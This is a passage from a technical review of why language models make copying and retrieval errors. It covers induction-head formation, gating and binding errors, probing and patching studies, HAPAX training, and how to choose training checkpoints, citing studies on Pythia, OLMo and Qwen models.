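More training on ordinary text was a poor substitute. A RoPE model with 730 million parameters copied 11.0% of the 2K lopsided strings after pretraining on 15 billion tokens and 29.2% after 100 billion. It copied none of the 4K strings after either amount of training. Position encoding clearly matters for this failure in models of this size. The basis for applying the same explanation to the commercial models is that they show the same two symptoms, trouble with length and trouble with repetition.

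### Later copying tests

In October 2026, Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce a marked span of a contract, a scientific paper, a piece of code or a random sequence. They describe two kinds of error. A model may replace a token within the span with a plausible alternative, or it may fail to stop where the span ends. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the frontier models they studied, reproduced 56.03% of contract spans exactly, according to the review in Kutomanov (2026), *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*. Contracts are ordinary prose, so these errors aren't confined to artificial patterns.

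The same review covers work by Guo and colleagues, who found that frontier models copy random strings almost flawlessly but, like toy models, can fail badly on long runs of one character. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 in one case and 224 in another. Together with the results on repeated blocks, this suggests that the kind of text matters more than its length.

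Wen and colleagues had already tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in June, so the later results extend the finding to new material more than to a new generation of models. Developers have since released stronger flagship models, and how well they copy remains an open question.

### Encoded but not used

The discussion so far concerns finding the answer, but a model could also find the right value and then fail to output it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) tests for this with prompts that assign apple to KEY1 and banana to KEY2, with filler text after each assignment, and then ask for KEY1. A harder version gives one key several values in turn and asks for the first. Every answer is a single token from a set $C$ of about 50 candidate words, so a random guess from the set is right about 2% of the time.

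The prompt ends just where the answer should begin, and the researchers compare the logits $z$ at that point. If $V$ is the right answer, they define

$$\text{gate gap} = \max_{v \in C} z(v) - \max_{x \notin C} z(x)$$

$$\text{value gap} = z(V) - \max_{v \in C,\, v \neq V} z(v)$$

A negative gate gap indicates a *gating error*, in which the top token is not a candidate but, for example, a punctuation mark. A positive gate gap with a negative value gap indicates a *binding error*, in which the model outputs the wrong candidate, such as banana instead of apple. The two errors may need different remedies, because a model that makes a gating error can still rank apple above banana. In one test, with the wrong word scattered through 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right word first among the candidates in 90.7% of trials but output it in only 24.0%.

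Karim and colleagues tested whether the right value was present inside the model during binding errors. They used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict information from a model's activations. They trained it on half of the trials and tested it on the binding errors in the other half. At a distance of 256 tokens in the two-key task, the probe recovered the right value from Qwen2.5-3B's final layer in 74% of these errors, against 2% by chance. Halfway through the model, it recovered the right value in only 8%. So in most of these errors, the right value reached the final layer, but a wrong one got the higher logit.

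The effect is weaker in other settings. The probe's accuracy dropped to 39% at 512 tokens, and in the harder task it was 35% at 256 tokens and 12% at 512. A probe can also detect information that the rest of the model cannot use. The 74% accuracy shows that a classifier trained to look for the value could often find it, but not that the model retrieved the value normally and then discarded it.

Activation patching gave a rough idea of where the competition takes place. The researchers ran each prompt with random filler, which models handled well, and with filler that repeated the wrong answer. They then copied activations from the first run into the second. In three models from different developers, some of the late attention layers moved the output back towards the right answer, while the feed-forward networks in the last layers tended to move it away. In Gemma-2-2b-it, ablating one head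 made the right answer more competitive, and ablating another made it less so. This kind of error may therefore depend on the balance between several components, as Rai and colleagues found for parentheses.

Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score at a distance of 1,024 from 0 to 399 out of 400, which confirms that distance was the problem. But each repetition gives the model a more recent copy to retrieve, so the result doesn't show why the model failed to retrieve the original.

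Most of these errors are frequent, not residual. The full results for Qwen2.5-3B on the two-key task show how quickly a model passes from one regime to the other, and how much the filler matters:

| Filler | Distance | Accuracy | Gating errors (share of errors) | Binding errors (share of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer scattered through it | 128 | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong answer scattered through it | 256 | 10.7% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
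| Wrong answer scattered through it | 1,024 | 0% | 3.3% | 96.8% |
| One token repeated | 128 | 3.0% | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| One token repeated | 256 | 2.6% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| One token repeated | 1,024 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With 800 trials per row, the 99.9% in the first row corresponds to a single error. Doubling the distance produced more than 700 errors, about a third of them gating errors. Gemma-2-2B, which was 99.5% accurate at 256 tokens, made four errors. All five errors in the near-perfect range were binding errors, which is suggestive, but five cases are far too few to establish the mix of error types.

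If a researcher lengthened the filler to collect more failures, the mix of failures would therefore depend on what the filler contained. She would conclude that the model fails to answer if the filler was one repeated token, but that it picks the wrong value if the filler had wrong answers scattered through it.

### Losing one's place

Real copying tasks often require changes, as when someone asks for a document with certain terms replaced. Kutomanov studied a simplified version in which a model receives a text of unrelated words and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another, and has to reproduce the text with all the replacements. The task combines copying with looking up each word in the list of rules.

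Scoring such answers is harder than it seems. Suppose the text has seven lines and the model writes lines 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. It has lost its place once, and everything else is right. A program that compares the answer with the correct text line by line will mark everything from the fifth line on as wrong. Kutomanov instead aligns the two texts by content and then measures three things:

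- *Synchronisation* is the share of positions at which a word of the answer has a counterpart in the correct text. Skipped and repeated passages lower it.
- *Rule execution* is the probability that the model replaces a word correctly, given that it has kept its place.
- A *misfire* occurs when the model keeps its place but applies a rule to a word that no rule covers.

Line-by-line scoring counted every GPT-4o mini failure as a failure to follow a rule. After realignment, at most 16% of those failures were wrong replacements in the right place. Most of the others came from answers in which the model had lost its place or the old scoring could no longer match the lines. Where the model kept its place, it made 94.6% of the replacements correctly and changed only 0.66% of the words it should have left alone. But there were many more of those words, so unneeded changes (about 33,000) outnumbered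 wrong replacements (about 29,000).

Kutomanov then measured seven models from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA, most of them small or inexpensive. In all seven, synchronisation worsened towards the end of the answer. Increasing the share of words to be replaced made every model lose its place and misfire more often, but its effect on rule execution varied. As the share rose from its lowest level to every word in the text, the estimated odds of a wrong replacement rose 69-fold in Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and fell 78-fold in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Errors that respond in opposite ways to the same change are unlikely to have a single cause, but the study covers only outputs and can't identify the causes.

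Many of these failures come from loads so heavy that the whole answer breaks down. For GPT-4o mini, the heaviest loads made up 32% of requests but accounted for 80% of synchronisation and rule-execution failures, and only 54% of misfires. Misfires are therefore a larger share of the errors at lighter loads, which are closer to a mature model's usual conditions.

### Classes of error

Diluted attention, misdirected attention and ambiguous matches are proposed causes of errors inside the model. The other error classes in these studies describe outputs, and any of them could have several causes. For example, an ambiguous match could make a model lose its place in a long copy or give the wrong value for a key.

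| Class | Level | What happens | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diluted attention | Cause | Attention spreads over so many positions that the right one no longer determines the output | Liu and colleagues: proof about bounded attention scores |
| Misdirected attention | Cause | A head puts nearly all its weight on a wrong position | Liu and colleagues: proof and examples in one-layer models |
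| Ambiguous match | Cause | Several places in the source fit the recent text, and the model continues from the wrong one | Wen and colleagues: repetition tests and small models |
| Gating error | Output | The model gives something that isn't a possible answer | Karim and colleagues: logits in key-and-value tasks |
| Binding error | Output | The model gives a possible answer that belongs to something else | Karim and colleagues: logits, probes and patching |
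| Lost place | Output | A long copy skips, repeats, or ends too early or too late | Kutomanov: alignment of whole answers |
| Local substitution | Output | The copy keeps its place, but a token in it is wrong, as in drift, misfires and failed replacements | Zhang and colleagues and Kutomanov: comparison with the correct text |

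## Checkpoints taken before induction heads form

The causes proposed for mature models' errors apply only to models with a circuit that usually works. Attention can be diluted or misdirected only if some head normally attends to the right place, and a match can be ambiguous only if the model has learned to match tokens. A checkpoint from early enough in training has no such circuit and fails at nearly every copying task. Its failures are easy to collect, but they may show only that the model hasn't learned to copy yet.

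### The formation window

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, using checkpoints from throughout training. To see how well a model used its context, they compared its *loss* at two positions in a text. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in nats, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Averaged over many texts, their in-context learning score is

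$$\text{Loss}(\text{500th token}) - \text{Loss}(\text{50th token})$$

A model that gains nothing from the extra 450 tokens scores 0, and the score becomes more negative as the model uses them better. The two positions are arbitrary, but other choices gave similar results.

Early in training, the gap between the model's losses at positions 50 and 500 was less than 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, it jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. In the smallest models, the jump came at 1 to 3 billion tokens. In a large model, it comes only 1% to 2% of the way through training.

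Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window. The ordinary training loss also fell unusually fast, leaving a visible bump in an otherwise smooth curve. One-layer models, which can't form the two-head circuit, showed no jump, no bump and no induction heads.

This timing could be a coincidence, or some third change could cause both the jump and the heads. So the researchers altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. Their "smeared key" design does the job of the previous-token head by letting each head $h$ mix the previous position's key into the current one:

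$$k^h_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k^h_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. With this change, one layer is enough for induction. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models should now show it and two-layer models should show it sooner, and both happened.

Ablation provided the most direct evidence. In small models without feed-forward networks, induction heads produced almost all of the gain from context, from the start of the window to the end of training. Results were similar in small models with feed-forward networks, but the heads' share is harder to measure there because the heads and the networks can interact. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 checkpoints of each, so the match in timing is weaker evidence. Larger models can also contain other circuits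 that combine heads from different layers, and those might form in the same window. The researchers therefore call the evidence that induction heads account for most of the gain strong and causal for the smallest models, but only medium and correlational for large ones.

A study of retrieval errors needs the narrower claim that, before the window in which induction heads form, a model has no heads that copy literally. The prefix-matching scores support this at every model size examined.

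### What models predict without the circuit

Before the window, loss fell over about the first 50 tokens of a text and then levelled off. The model could pick up the language and type of document, but it gained little from anything later. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that induction heads emerge only after a model has learned bigrams, meaning which token tends to follow which in the training data. It also describes an experiment by Edelman and colleagues, who used sequences made from a small set of symbols. The model had to infer from each sequence how likely each symbol was to follow another. Its predictions first treated all symbols as equally likely, then matched how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence, and only later matched how often each pair of symbols had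 appeared.

The story about Ada Quill breaks off after a second "Ada". A model without induction heads might continue with a common word such as "was", a word that often follows "Ada" in its training data, such as "Lovelace", or a word the story uses often. If the story mentions Quill often enough, the model might even predict "Quill" correctly. But none of these predictions depends on "Quill" having followed "Ada", so they would stay about the same if a researcher moved "Quill" to another sentence.

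Models also start making new errors during the formation window. Olsson and colleagues tracked individual tokens in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" follows the first two uses of "Mrs". When "Mrs Potter" first appears, models predicted "Potter" less well after the window than before it, because they now gave "Dursley" more probability. This error resembles the ambiguous matches that Wen and colleagues described in copying tasks, though it isn't a retrieval error, since the text doesn't determine the answer. It comes from applying the copying rule, so it can't be studied in a checkpoint that lacks the rule.

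### Half-built circuits

Induction heads form quickly but not instantly, so a checkpoint saved while they are forming can have some parts of the circuit working and others missing. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied this in two-layer transformers without feed-forward networks. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters. The model has to give that character's label. Labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model can't memorise them.

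There were five labels, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model soon reached 50% and stayed there for a while. It had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the sequence, but it gave them equal probability. Its typical mistake during this plateau was to give the other character's label. This resembles the binding errors that Karim and colleagues found, except that here the model had no way to tell the two labels apart. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

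To find out what delayed the circuit's formation, Singh and colleagues used a method called *clamping*. Throughout a training run, they fixed some activations at the values a finished component would produce and let the model learn the rest. If the remaining part improves smoothly from the start, it is probably a single skill. A plateau followed by a sudden drop in the loss suggests that several parts still have to develop together. For simplicity, these runs used only one second-layer head.

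| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
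| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth |

They conclude that three separate parts must be in place: the previous-token head, matching and copying. Varying the data supported this division. Adding more characters delayed matching but not copying, and adding more labels did the reverse.

The type of failure should depend on which part is missing. Without the previous-token head or the matching step, the second head has no basis for choosing a position, so its attention spreads out and looks like diluted attention. Without the copying step, the head would attend to the right label but not raise that label's logit. This would resemble the errors in which Karim and colleagues could recover the right value from the final layer even though the model gave a wrong one.

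Which of these failures a checkpoint shows depends on the order in which the parts develop. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simplified two-layer transformer, copying always develops first, then matching, then attention to the previous token. Until the last two are in place, the model outputs roughly an average of everything in its context. This lowers the loss because the average includes the right answer, and it fits the 50% plateau well. The proof assumes that every weight starts at zero and that the inputs are unrelated vectors, so the order may differ in a real language model.

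A partly formed circuit can therefore produce the same wrong answer as a fully formed one, and even a similar spread of attention. Multiplying all the attention scores by a constant above 1 should distinguish the two. If a mature head gives the right position the highest score but by too small a margin, this sharpens its attention and may fix the answer. Sharpening can't help a circuit with no matching step, because its scores contain no information about the right position. The character task would be convenient for testing this because the same model errs on half of the sequences at the plateau and on about one in 10,000 at the end.

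A fully formed circuit is also redundant. Ablating the strongest second-layer head in Singh and colleagues' full model lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and ablating any other head had almost no effect. When they ablated every second-layer head except the strongest, accuracy was still about 98%. A fault in one head of a mature model will therefore often have no visible effect, whereas a single missing component can stop a partly formed circuit from working. The mature model's remaining errors may require several faults at once, or one fault that affects all the redundant heads.

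Whether a checkpoint predates formation also depends on the task. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, trained models on chains of look-ups, like those needed to solve "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?". In a 24-layer model, an induction head emerged first, and later heads reused it to follow the chain further. A checkpoint taken between those stages could copy well in one step and still lack the circuit for two steps.

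### Choosing a checkpoint by step number

A researcher who wants a checkpoint from before the window, or from after it, needs to know when the window opens. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters. If each training step uses $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, induction heads begin to form after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

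steps. Model size made no significant difference. Converted into tokens, the predicted and observed formation points had a correlation of 0.986.

Pythia models train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, so the formula predicts that induction heads start forming at about step 400, or 0.8 billion tokens. The nearest public checkpoints are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000. Step 256 is probably the last one without induction heads, and they may be partly formed by step 512. Step 1,000 is too late for a pre-formation study in Pythia, but it would be well before formation in a model trained on 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, where formation would start at about step 2,900.

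Counting tokens instead of steps doesn't solve the problem. The second model forms induction heads after about 48 million tokens, far fewer than Pythia. According to the formula, doubling the batch size reduces the steps needed by 23% but raises the tokens needed by 55%. The 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported therefore apply to their own training set-up, and other models may form induction heads much earlier.

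The formula also calls for some caution. All six Pythia models in the fit share one batch size and one context length, so the fit covers only one configuration at that scale. The formula predicts when prefix matching starts to rise, which is slightly before the right token becomes the model's top answer. Induction heads may not form at all if copying rarely helps predict the text. They never formed in models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. In a separate test with semi-artificial text, Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it, and heads did not form when either was too low.

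Context length has a more complicated effect than the formula implies. Muşat and colleagues prove that formation time in their simplified model grows with the square of the number of labelled items in the context, but Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form in fewer steps when contexts are longer. These results are compatible. Longer contexts contain more distractors, which make matching harder to learn. In ordinary text, they also provide more repeated phrases to learn from and more predictions per step, whereas Muşat and colleagues' model makes only one prediction per sequence.

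The formula is most useful for choosing which checkpoint to examine. Measuring prefix-matching scores at that checkpoint takes little compute and shows directly whether it has induction heads. In OLMo, the heads may already have formed by the first checkpoint after training starts, which Aoyama and colleagues note comes at about 4 billion tokens.

### Training a model without copying

Even a well-chosen early checkpoint is seriously flawed as a model of a missing circuit, because it lacks nearly everything else too. If it fails to continue "Ada" with "Quill", the cause might be the missing induction head, but it might also be that the model barely represents rare surnames. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) separates these causes with a method called HAPAX, named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. HAPAX trains a model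 normally but ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair already seen in the context. If "Ada Quill" has appeared once, predicting "Quill" after a later "Ada" does not count toward the loss.

They trained two models with one billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, using Pythia's design and settings, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX. The method excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. The table compares their accuracy:

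| Task | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated random sequence (step 5,000) | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Give the first of five listed words | 95.6% | 17.1% |
| Extract a person's name from a text | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Give a country's capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Turn a verb into the past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Average of 34 tasks that need more than copying | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same 34 tasks, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

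Each prompt included five solved examples before the question, except in the first task. The last two rows differ because some of the 34 tasks have few possible answers, so the correct answer often appears among the examples and a model can benefit from copying it.

A control run shows that having fewer tokens to learn from didn't cause the loss of copying. When the researchers ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, the model still continued 93.5% of the repeated sequences correctly at step 5,000. A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, showed similar trends.

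So a model can be bad at copying and otherwise about as capable as its ordinary counterpart. This also changes how to read Olsson and colleagues' evidence. The HAPAX model's in-context learning score got worse during training even as the model learned to give capitals and past tenses from examples. When Şahin and colleagues computed the score only at positions where copying couldn't help, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump. The jump seems to measure the arrival of copying, and is little evidence about other ways of learning from context. That makes it useful for studying retrieval errors, because copying is the skill in question.

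HAPAX also discourages copying, rather than just leaving the circuit out. Once "Mrs Dursley" has appeared, later uses of "Mrs" count towards the loss only when a different word follows, so training rewards the model for avoiding "Dursley". The attention heads show signs of this. Only one of 128 reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Of the ten heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. Some of the HAPAX model's errors may therefore come from heads that find the right token and suppress it, which couldn't happen in a checkpoint from before the window.

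### A baseline for a missing circuit

For tasks that depend on induction, a checkpoint taken before the window therefore fails the second premise of the proxy argument. A checkpoint with a half-built circuit is less clear-cut, but it still errs because it lacks a part that a mature model has.

These checkpoints can still be useful as a baseline. Suppose a mature model continues the story with "Lovelace" instead of "Quill". The induction circuit may have failed to respond to this prompt, or it may have raised the logit of "Quill" too little to overcome a phrase familiar from training. The output is the same in both cases, and a checkpoint from before the window might well produce "Lovelace" too.

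The researcher can distinguish them by moving "Quill" to another sentence, so that it no longer follows "Ada", and measuring the logit difference between "Quill" and "Lovelace" again. The difference should hardly change in the early checkpoint, and that small change shows how much variation to expect without a working circuit. If the difference changes much more in the mature model, the circuit was active but outweighed by something stronger. If it changes as little as in the early checkpoint, the circuit was effectively absent on that prompt, and the researcher can then check whether the previous-token head wrote information about "Ada" at "Quill".

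Ablating the mature model's induction heads would provide another baseline while preserving the model's vocabulary and general knowledge. Because the heads can compensate for one another, the researcher would have to remove many at once, which could disturb the later layers. The early checkpoint is immature, the ablated model may be damaged, and a HAPAX model has partly learned to avoid repetition. An error pattern that appears in all three is more likely to come from the missing circuit than from any of these flaws.

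## Checkpoints taken while the copying circuit is still changing

A checkpoint from just after the formation window has induction heads but still makes many errors. It can satisfy the second premise of the proxy argument, since its errors may come from faulty copying rather than an inability to copy. This makes it a better candidate for a proxy than a checkpoint with no copying circuit. The third premise, that further training makes the errors rarer without changing their cause, is harder to satisfy because the circuit is still changing.

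### Getting worse before getting better

Dahiya and Blondin tested Pythia models on the kind of sentence that Sun and Toneva used. For example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the text stops where "Mary" should come next. Every sentence mentions the correct name once and the other name twice. Either name can come first, so position alone doesn't determine the answer. They counted a prompt as correct if the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

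The models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters all started near 50% accuracy, fell well below it, and later rose to almost 100%. The 160M model reached its lowest accuracy, 31.7%, at step 2,000. By then it probably had induction heads, since the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that they start to form in Pythia at about step 400. Meanwhile, the model's loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000, so the dip in accuracy was not visible in the loss curve.

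The dip also appeared in nine other 160M runs, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the initial parameters. All nine fell below 50%, with low points between 14.7% and 36.3%. The dip persisted with new names, new sentence templates and names two tokens long.

The 31.7% accuracy measures only how often the model ranked the correct name above the repeated one. At that low point, its most likely next token was neither name on 98.67% of prompts, and it gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. In Karim and colleagues' terms, nearly all of the model's outputs were gating errors, while the experiments concern an underlying binding error. They explain why "John" outranked "Mary", but not why some other word outranked both.

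### Copying without suppression

To find the source of the wrong preference, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each attention head in turn and selected the heads whose replacement shifted the model towards the correct name. In the 160M model, they selected 21 of 144 heads. Keeping this list fixed, they then used prompts with different names and templates, and replaced the 21 heads' outputs at the final position with averages from sentences in which no name repeats. The logit difference rose by 0.804, and similar tests raised it by 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. The selected heads were therefore pushing the models towards the wrong name at the low point.

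The heads might have been copying "John" or responding to repetition in some less specific way. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers replaced only the value vectors at the first "John" with those from a sentence that had a different name there, leaving the second "John" unchanged. In the 160M model, the logit of "John" fell by about 2.0 and the logit of the substituted name rose by about 2.3, so the heads were copying the name represented in the value vectors. The test doesn't depend on how the heads located that name, so they need not be induction heads.

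Another possibility was that the model gives a name a bonus for appearing twice. Let $z_{11}$ be a name's logit when it fills both of John's places, $z_{10}$ and $z_{01}$ its logit when it fills only the first or only the second, and $z_{00}$ its logit when it fills neither. A bonus would make

$$I = z_{11} - z_{10} - z_{01} + z_{00}$$

positive. In the 160M model it was −1.052, and it was negative in the larger models too. Two mentions added less than the sum of their separate effects, which rules out this kind of bonus.

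The importance of the particular list of heads is less certain. For the 160M model, the researchers assembled 200 other sets of 21 heads from the same layers, with similar attention patterns and outputs. Replacing any of these sets changed the logit difference by −0.023 to +0.056, compared with +1.092 for the chosen set on the same prompts. But in the 160M model they trained themselves, the best of the 200 alternative sets had almost the same effect as the chosen one (+0.316 compared with +0.319).

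A mature model also copies names, but it counteracts copying the wrong one. In the finished 160M model, head 9 of layer 8 does this through copy suppression. From the final position, it puts 93% of its attention on the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. When accuracy was lowest, the same head put only 0.9% of its attention there and had almost no direct effect on the logit. By step 3,000, when accuracy was recovering, the share had risen to 85%.

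The researchers' own 160M run, with its closely spaced checkpoints, shows the order more clearly. The copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, and a larger group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000.

### One patch with opposite effects

Dahiya and Blondin also used activation patching to test how the model uses the second "John". They ran the same sentence with "Alice" in its place and copied the activations from layers 3 to 5 into the run with "John". At the low point, this raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200, so on average the model now preferred the correct name. At the end of training, the same patch lowered the difference from +3.790 to −0.333, and on average the model now preferred the wrong name.

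The effect didn't depend on importing "Alice". Random vectors of the same length produced almost identical changes, and random replacements elsewhere in the sentence never changed direction between the two checkpoints:

| Activations replaced | Change at the low point | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John", from the sentence with "Alice" | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second "John", random | +0.920 | −4.126 |
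| First "John", random | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| "Mary", random | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Token after the first "John", random | −0.815 | −4.450 |

A plausible explanation is that information at the second "John" at first only adds support for that name. Later, the suppressing head attends to that position and uses the information there to lower the name's logit, so destroying the information disables the suppression.

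A researcher who used only the early checkpoint at the low point as a proxy for the finished model would conclude that information at the second name causes the error and that removing it would fix the error. In the finished model, removing that information would cause the error.

The warning may not apply to every failure, though, because −4.123 is an average over all prompts, and the mature model gets nearly all of them right. The average shows that the normal role of the second name has reversed, but not what happens on the few prompts where the mature model fails. If the suppressing head doesn't attend to the second "John" on one of those prompts, nothing would counteract the copying, again, and the early checkpoint would be a good proxy for that error. To test this, a researcher would have to apply the patch only to the prompts the mature model gets wrong. If the logit difference rose,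 as it does at the low point, the two errors could have the same cause.

Such failures may be uncommon because the mature models don't depend on one head. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the main suppressing head's output with its average, accuracy was 77.7% in the 160M model, 90.0% in the 410M model and 99.3% in the 1B model. So even disabling the head completely in the 1B model would produce the wrong preference on fewer than 1% of prompts.

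### A different circuit or a weaker one?

Dahiya and Blondin reject the idea that the low point is a faint version of the mature circuit, with every component doing its final job but less strongly. A weaker mature circuit should produce a small preference for "Mary", and disrupting the second "John" should reduce that preference. At the low point, the preference is instead for "John", and disrupting the second "John" shifts it toward "Mary".

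They also tested whether the suppressing head was already doing its mature job, but too weakly, by multiplying its output by 16 at the low point. This moved the 160M model's logit difference only from −0.753 to −0.535, and its accuracy only from 31.7% to 36.3%. The 410M model's accuracy also stayed well below 50%. The test rules out an output that was merely too weak, but not attention that was too diffuse, which amplification wouldn't repair.

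A parameter transplant had a much larger effect. The researchers gave the suppressing head at the low point its parameters from the end of training, and measured the share of the gap that this closed as

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{transplant}} - \text{LD}_{\text{low}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{end}} - \text{LD}_{\text{low}}}$$

where LD is the mean logit difference.

| Model | LD at low point | LD after transplant | LD at end | Gap closed | Accuracy before and after |
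|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35% | 31.7%, 68.7% |
| 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 68% | 29.3%, 89.3% |
| 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 41% | 36.3%, 81.0% |

The maturity of the transplanted parameters doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because transplanting eight other heads together closed only −5%, 11% and 6% of the gap. In the 410M model, transplanting eight heads that promote the correct name along with the suppressing head raised the share of the gap closed from 68% to 88%. One missing skill therefore accounts for much of the early error, but not all of it.

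This changes how the checkpoint fits the second premise. The model can copy, but its copying fails because it lacks the suppressing part of the mature procedure. Whether such a checkpoint "has the procedure" depends on whether we define the procedure as copying a name or as choosing between two names.

The full account, in which copying comes first and suppression later, covers only three Pythia sizes. Related interventions also reverse their effect in Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo-1B. The early effect in OLMo was only +0.045, compared with −5.137 at the end. Dahiya and Blondin don't claim that all these models contain the same circuit. Their tasks are highly structured, and Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly when the change happens.

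It is unclear why copying develops before suppression. Suppression might become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the order might come from the training data. Telling these explanations apart would require changing the data or interfering with copying during training.

### Heads that change jobs

In the public 160M model, the copying heads that did harm at the low point eventually became helpful. One of the main attractions of early checkpoints is that a researcher can follow the same head through training, but the head's function may change along the way.

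In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) measured how often induction heads change in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Xu ran up to ten checkpoints of each model on sequences of 256 random tokens containing the pattern A B … A. A head counted as an induction head if its attention from the second A to B was at least 50 times a uniform baseline.

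About two-thirds of the final induction heads already passed the test after 0.3% of training in OLMo, 0.8% in OLMoE and 2% in Pythia. The two-thirds figure is rough because the final sets contained only three or four heads. Pythia's 2% is an upper limit because the main series of checkpoints has none between steps 512 and 3,000. In a separate measurement at step 1,000, or 0.7% of training, one Pythia head already gave B 125 times the baseline.

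But the early heads and the final heads were not the same set. If $E$ is the set of heads that passed at the first checkpoint where any did, and $F$ is the final set, their overlap is

$$J = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|E \cup F|}$$

The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. With any threshold between 30 and 100 times the baseline, it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. Similar overlaps can result from different changes, though. In OLMo, new heads joined and none left, and a set that grows from one head to three has an overlap of one-third without losing any. In the other two models, strong heads also dropped out. Two OLMoE heads fell from about 160 times the baseline to 3 times or less, while a Pythia head that was absent at first finished at 113 times.

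Losing the induction pattern doesn't always mean leaving the circuit. Xu ablated heads that had lost it and found that their importance depended on what they had become:

| Heads ablated | Effect on accuracy when the circuit formed | Effect at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three former induction heads, now attention sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| OLMoE: all former induction heads | −10.3 points | −4.0 points |
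| OLMoE: one former induction head, now an attention sink | not measured | −0.3 points |
| OLMoE: one former induction head, now a duplicate-token head | not measured | −3.1 points |
| OLMoE: one head that was always a duplicate-token head | not measured | −3.2 points |

An *attention sink* puts most of its attention on the first token of the text, whatever the text contains. Heads that became sinks no longer mattered for copying, and none reverted in any of the three models. A *duplicate-token head* attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the version of the induction circuit that Li and colleagues describe, the early head finds the first A, so a head that becomes a duplicate-token head can still contribute to copying, though a search for only the induction pattern would miss it.

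The ablation results need caution because the finished models got only 4% to 5% of Xu's test sequences right. A loss of 3 points is most of that score, but models this inaccurate aren't mature at the task. The billion-parameter model that Şahin and colleagues trained in the ordinary way continued 93.7% of repeated random sequences correctly. Xu's test, which has a single pair among random tokens, must be much harder, and the heads that matter for it may not be the ones that matter when copying works. Xu compared each ablation with random ablations in the same layers, which helps separate real effects from noise but doesn't address the models' low accuracy.

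Each model also had only one training run, so another run might lose different heads. The finding that former induction heads can remain useful as duplicate-token heads comes from OLMoE alone.

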